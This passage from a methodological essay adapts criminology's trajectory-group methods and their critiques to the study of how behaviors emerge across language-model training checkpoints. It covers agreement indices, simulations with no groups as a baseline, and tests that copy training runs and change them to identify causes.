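Although 80% of the behaviors kept their group, the index is only .32 because it corrects for chance, and two random divisions into halves would also agree on many pairs.

Fitting a shorter stretch of training can lower the index even when the two sets of groups are consistent. Suppose the full curves give three groups, with ten behaviors that appear early, five that appear late and five that never appear. Halfway through training, the late behaviors look the same as those that never appear, so the shorter fit gives two groups of ten, and the index is .73. The researcher should therefore also check whether each final group came from a single earlier group. If a group is real, a shorter window can merge it with another group but shouldn't split its members across several.

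Starting the analysis later in training is the better test for a cat's cradle. If the researcher drops the first quarter of training, behaviors that had already risen by then should move from the rising group to the high one. If the clustering model instead fills the rising group with new members, the shapes of its groups probably come from the choice of window.

High agreement across seeds is necessary for real groups but doesn't prove that they exist. If we again take the 100 flat curves, divide them at the middle of their range, and retest the same cases at 20 checkpoints with fresh noise, about 96% of the cases fall on the same side, which gives an index of about .86. The levels are stable between tests, so any division of them will be stable too. The token curves that Chang and colleagues compared also repeated closely from run to run, without showing any groups.

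Researchers therefore need to compare the real index with the index from simulations that have no groups but keep each case's position in the range from run to run. If the simulations give .86 and the real data give .88, the agreement across seeds confirms that behaviors differ reliably but is not evidence of groups. It also helps to check where the cases that switch groups lie. In a continuum, most will be near a boundary, but well-separated groups should have few cases near a boundary at all.

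When each case is a run, this comparison isn't possible, because a run with a new seed is a new case. The researcher can compare only the shapes of the groups and the share of runs in each. With ten runs per size, as in PolyPythias, those shares would be very uncertain.

### What groups explain

The last objection is that a group describes a trajectory without explaining it. Sampson and Laub looked in Nagin and Tremblay's paper for what the method had taught criminologists and found five lessons, including that children with more risk factors offend more and that chronic offenders commit more violence. Sampson and Laub traced these findings to much older research, and thought the rest were basic principles of statistics or research design. A study of checkpoints could easily repeat what is already known too, if its main finding were that models learn hard tasks later than easy ones.

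Sampson and Laub also argued that establishing causes takes better research designs, not better descriptions. Nagin and Tremblay had used Head Start, an American preschool program for poor families, to show what groups could contribute. They argued that comparing its pupils with richer children who weren't eligible would be speculation, so researchers need to find comparable children first. Sampson and Laub agreed, but said researchers should run an experiment or, failing that, match children on what was known about them before the program.

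Brame and colleagues' defense of description is partly convincing here, because researchers need to know which patterns exist before they try to explain them. But the same pattern can have different causes. Wheeler notes that criminologists often read trajectory groups as evidence that people on different curves are fundamentally different, when the curves may only reflect how strongly each year's behavior depends on the previous year's. It is very hard to tell from observational data which explanation is right.

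### Changing the training

Unlike a person's life, a training run can be copied. Suppose two runs differ only in their seeds, and halfway through training one is much more sycophantic than the other. They may belong to different groups, or the gap between them may be temporary. A researcher can resume each run ten times from that checkpoint, with the remaining data in a different order each time, and track whether the average gap between the two sets closes.

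If the difference came from drift like that in Wheeler's simulation, the gap in log-odds would shrink by a tenth at each checkpoint, and after 15 checkpoints only about 21% of it would remain. If each set of copies instead stays near its own level, the difference is lasting. It may not date from the start of training, since a later event could have produced it. Copying both runs again from earlier checkpoints would show roughly when the lasting difference arose.

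A researcher who thinks that a group has a particular cause can test this more directly by changing the cause and predicting which cases will switch groups. The runs proposed earlier for OLMo-3 7B, which add the instruction data sooner or leave it out, could test a whole "jumps in mid-training" group this way. Behaviors in other groups should mostly stay where they were. Changing the training set-up can also alter the groups themselves, as it did when Hu and colleagues' forks appeared and disappeared.

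For example, suppose the researcher predicts that 6 of 20 behaviors will change groups. In the new run, five of those six do, along with one of the other 14. If the six that changed groups were a random selection from the 20, the prediction would do at least this well about 0.2% of the time. But behaviors in one run affect each other, so 0.2% is too low, and the result would have to hold across several seeds.

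The test also needs a comparison run that changes only the seed, because some behaviors will change groups by chance. If three of 20 behaviors move in the comparison run, three moves after the intervention are not evidence that it had an effect. The prediction should name the behaviors and their new groups before the run starts, since almost any set of moves can be explained afterward.

Changes to the optimizer can be misleading. A higher learning rate, for example, may make every behavior emerge sooner, so that some leave the "late" group even though their order and the shapes of their trajectories stay the same. Refitting the groups against training loss instead of steps would remove much of this effect. Copying a mechanism between checkpoints, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns, avoids the problem because it doesn't change the rest of training, but it tests the cause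 of only one jump at a time.

Even a successful prediction is stronger evidence about the cause than about the groups. An intervention that makes every behavior appear slightly earlier will move those near a boundary into another group, just as adding an inch to everyone's height would move some people into the "tall" group. The individual curves can show whether the groups are distinct. If they are, the behaviors that move should end up among the members of their new group, and a weaker intervention, such as half the instruction data, should leave them mostly in one group or the other. If the behaviors are instead spread throughout the range between the groups, the intervention has moved them along a continuum.
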